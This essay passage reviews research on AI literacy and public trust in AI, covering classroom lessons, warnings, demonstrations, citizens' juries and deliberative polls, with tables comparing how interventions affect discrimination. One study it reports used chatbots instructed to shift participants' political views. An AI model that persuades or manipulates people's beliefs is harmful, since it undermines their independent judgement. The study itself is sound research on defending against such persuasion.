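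Tully and colleagues propose that AI appeals more to people who don't understand it because it seems more magical to them. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy considered AI less capable and were more afraid of its impact on humanity, but they were still more interested in using it. Pollsters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how knowledge relates to trust, depending on whether they asked about willingness to use AI or about its competence.

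The pattern also depends on the task. In another study, of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were keener to give it tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities, such as emotions, but less keen to give it other tasks. People who knew more therefore distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task, which might be a sign of better resolution. But Tully and colleagues didn't measure how well AI performs the tasks, and current models do many things that once seemed to require human qualities.

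Most of these studies ask people about using AI, but one comparison of 27 countries also covers trust in organisations that use it. People in countries with more AI expertise were less likely to agree that they trust companies using AI as much as other companies, or to agree with three other favourable statements. On average, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice another's expertise score, or under 4 points lower after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. The expertise score reflects things like AI job titles and online courses, so it may be a poor measure of what ordinary citizens know.

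The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of nine countries included an AI literacy scale called SAIL4ALL, as fg-zettelkasten notes. After controlling for awareness of AI, the institute found that people with higher literacy trusted AI slightly less.

These are all correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would lower their trust. The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as something that both users of AI and people affected by it need. Haritz and colleagues want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal, but few lessons are designed for that now. They cite a review of 133 classroom activities on machine learning, in which only about 3% covered both how an algorithm works and how it affects society.

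### Three courses with the same average effect

If a course on AI lowers trust, whether that is good depends on which answers or systems people stop trusting. Suppose a chatbot is right half the time, and students accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which is 65% of all its answers. Three courses each lower that overall share to 55%.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
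|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No course** | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| **Course A** | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| **Course B** | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| **Course C** | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |

A researcher who measured only average trust in AI would report the same result for three hypothetical courses with different effects. Course A makes students more cautious about every AI answer, so they avoid some mistakes and make an equal number of new ones. Course B teaches them to spot wrong answers. Course C makes them reject good answers without catching any more bad ones.

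A real lesson had an effect like Course C's. In a small experiment reported in 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru randomly assigned some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. Reading the text didn't significantly reduce that share, and it led students to ignore more of the right ones, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

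Other kinds of advice can work more like Course B. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, such as checking a story's source and web address. In the United States, the tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%, and some of that effect remained weeks later. The tips gave readers something to check in each headline, whereas a job applicant has nothing comparable to check in a score she never sees.

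### Warnings and news about risk

A warning can protect people from AI persuasion without making them better judges of AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked 3,208 Americans for their views on political topics and then had them talk to a chatbot instructed to change those views. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can make honest mistakes and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48%, which was only about two points on a 100-point scale because the chatbots didn't change views much even without the warning.

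In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, so the general warning may have been enough to make people wary.

The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by an average of 0.8 points out of 100, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a small rise. This is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust all AI could do more harm than good. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade. Without an honest chatbot for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning would also make people resist accurate information, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to future work. They measured the warning's effect only straight after the conversation, so it may not last until an election.

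Non-users are more likely to read about AI's dangers in the news. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but didn't make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, articles about catastrophic risks made readers more negative about AI. Neither study shows whether reading about these risks brought people's concern closer to the right level.

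### Showing people what AI can do

Many people who never use chatbots have little idea how good chatbots have become, and watching one work might correct that faster than reading about it. But whoever runs a demonstration chooses the examples, so a developer could show only successes and a campaign group only failures. In either case, the audience would learn little about how reliable the AI is.

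No published trial seems to have given non-users a live demonstration and then compared their beliefs with how well the system performs. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, in which people made bids after watching an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Each success was worth 50 cents, so a tool that kept succeeding at the same rate would be worth about 45 cents per diagram after one failure, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

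People trusted the better tools more, which they couldn't have done without seeing the results. But their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents, and they undervalued the best tool most. A fair demonstration can improve resolution, though perhaps not by much. It would also need a representative sample of tasks, and ten attempts would be far too few to judge a scan reader that misses one cancer in fifty.

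### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

Deliberation gives people more time. Organisers select a group that roughly resembles the population, provide briefing material, and let people question experts and discuss the issue before they reach a view.

In a study published in 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day citizens' juries on AI in Britain, with 18 people in each. The jurors had to choose between accurate AI systems that nobody could explain and less accurate ones that gave reasons. They preferred accuracy in health care, for tasks such as diagnosing strokes. In other areas, including the screening of job applicants, they valued explanations at least as much, partly because explanations help people find bias and improve their prospects. This sensible distinction would not have shown up in a poll about "AI" in general. But the study covered what people want from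 AI systems, and nobody tested whether the jurors had become better at telling which systems deserve trust.

Larger exercises have the same gap. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in all four countries thought AI had had a positive impact, and most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as people know they are talking to AI. Sixty randomly selected people in Belgium spent three weekends in 2024 discussing AI in Europe and drew up recommendations. People who take part in deliberative polls usually learn facts about the topic, but they can learn how AI works without learning how often a particular hiring tool fails.

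A deliberative panel that heard only from Geoffrey Hinton would probably leave more worried about AI than one that heard only from Yann LeCun. Inviting both is fairer, but it can also suggest that expert opinion is evenly divided when it isn't. A good safeguard, often used in deliberative polls, is to have people from opposing sides approve the briefing material and speakers.

The organiser also chooses the questions. Meta used its poll to ask how chatbots should behave, which is useful to a company that has already decided to build them. Meta didn't ask whether it should build them or whether the public should trust it to do so. Participants could therefore answer thoughtfully and still have no say on what matters most to a non-user.

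Small panels are also imprecise. Even a perfectly random sample of 60 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way on a vote. In practice, most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics or technology. Organisers can balance a panel by age and education, but balancing it by trust in institutions is harder because the most distrustful people may ignore the invitation.

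### Does anyone else trust the result?

Even a debate as large as *GM Nation?* reached only about one Briton in 3,000 through its meetings. Deliberation can calibrate a society only if everyone else hears the result and has good reason to believe it. In the evaluators' survey just after the debate, 71% of people had never heard of it. After interviewers described it, 66% agreed that it was a good way to involve the public. But 59% thought it would make no difference because the government had already made up its mind, and only 21% said it made them trust the government more to make the right decision.

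Their scepticism was largely justified. Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had only a minor influence and that the government later set its policy with no clear input from the results. People who are consulted and then ignored have good reason to trust the next consultation less.

Starting in 2010, Oregon convened panels of about two dozen randomly selected voters to study a ballot measure for several days and write a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2020 Kristinn Már and John Gastil reported experiments in which reading such statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate, even when the facts didn't suit their party. A similar panel could study the audits of a hiring tool and tell applicants in plain language what the auditors found. Its members would have no product to sell, though they would still depend on the auditors for the facts.

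### Which interventions improve discrimination?

The table shows whether each intervention has helped people tell which AI deserves trust. It includes the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which a language model's explanations used uncertain wording when the model's confidence was low.

| Intervention | Effect on average trust or attitudes | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressing doubt about doubtful answers** | Brought it closer to the models' accuracy | Improved |
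| **Showing a tool's successes and failures** | Lower after more failures | Improved, but people reacted too little |
| **Teaching students how ChatGPT works** | Lower for right answers | Probably worse |
| **Warning about AI persuasion** | No clear change | Untested |
| **News about catastrophic risks** | More concern | Untested |
| **Certification labels** | Higher in some studies | Untested |
| **Citizens' juries and deliberative polls** | Varies | Untested |

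Both successful interventions gave people evidence about the particular answer or tool they had to judge, while most of the others told them about AI in general. But the participants in both judged answers or diagrams they could see, and none was waiting for an employer's decision. An experiment for non-users could give job applicants the measured error rates of several screening tools, then ask them a month later which tools they expect to treat them fairly. Researchers could run it cheaply if vendors or auditors published the error rates.
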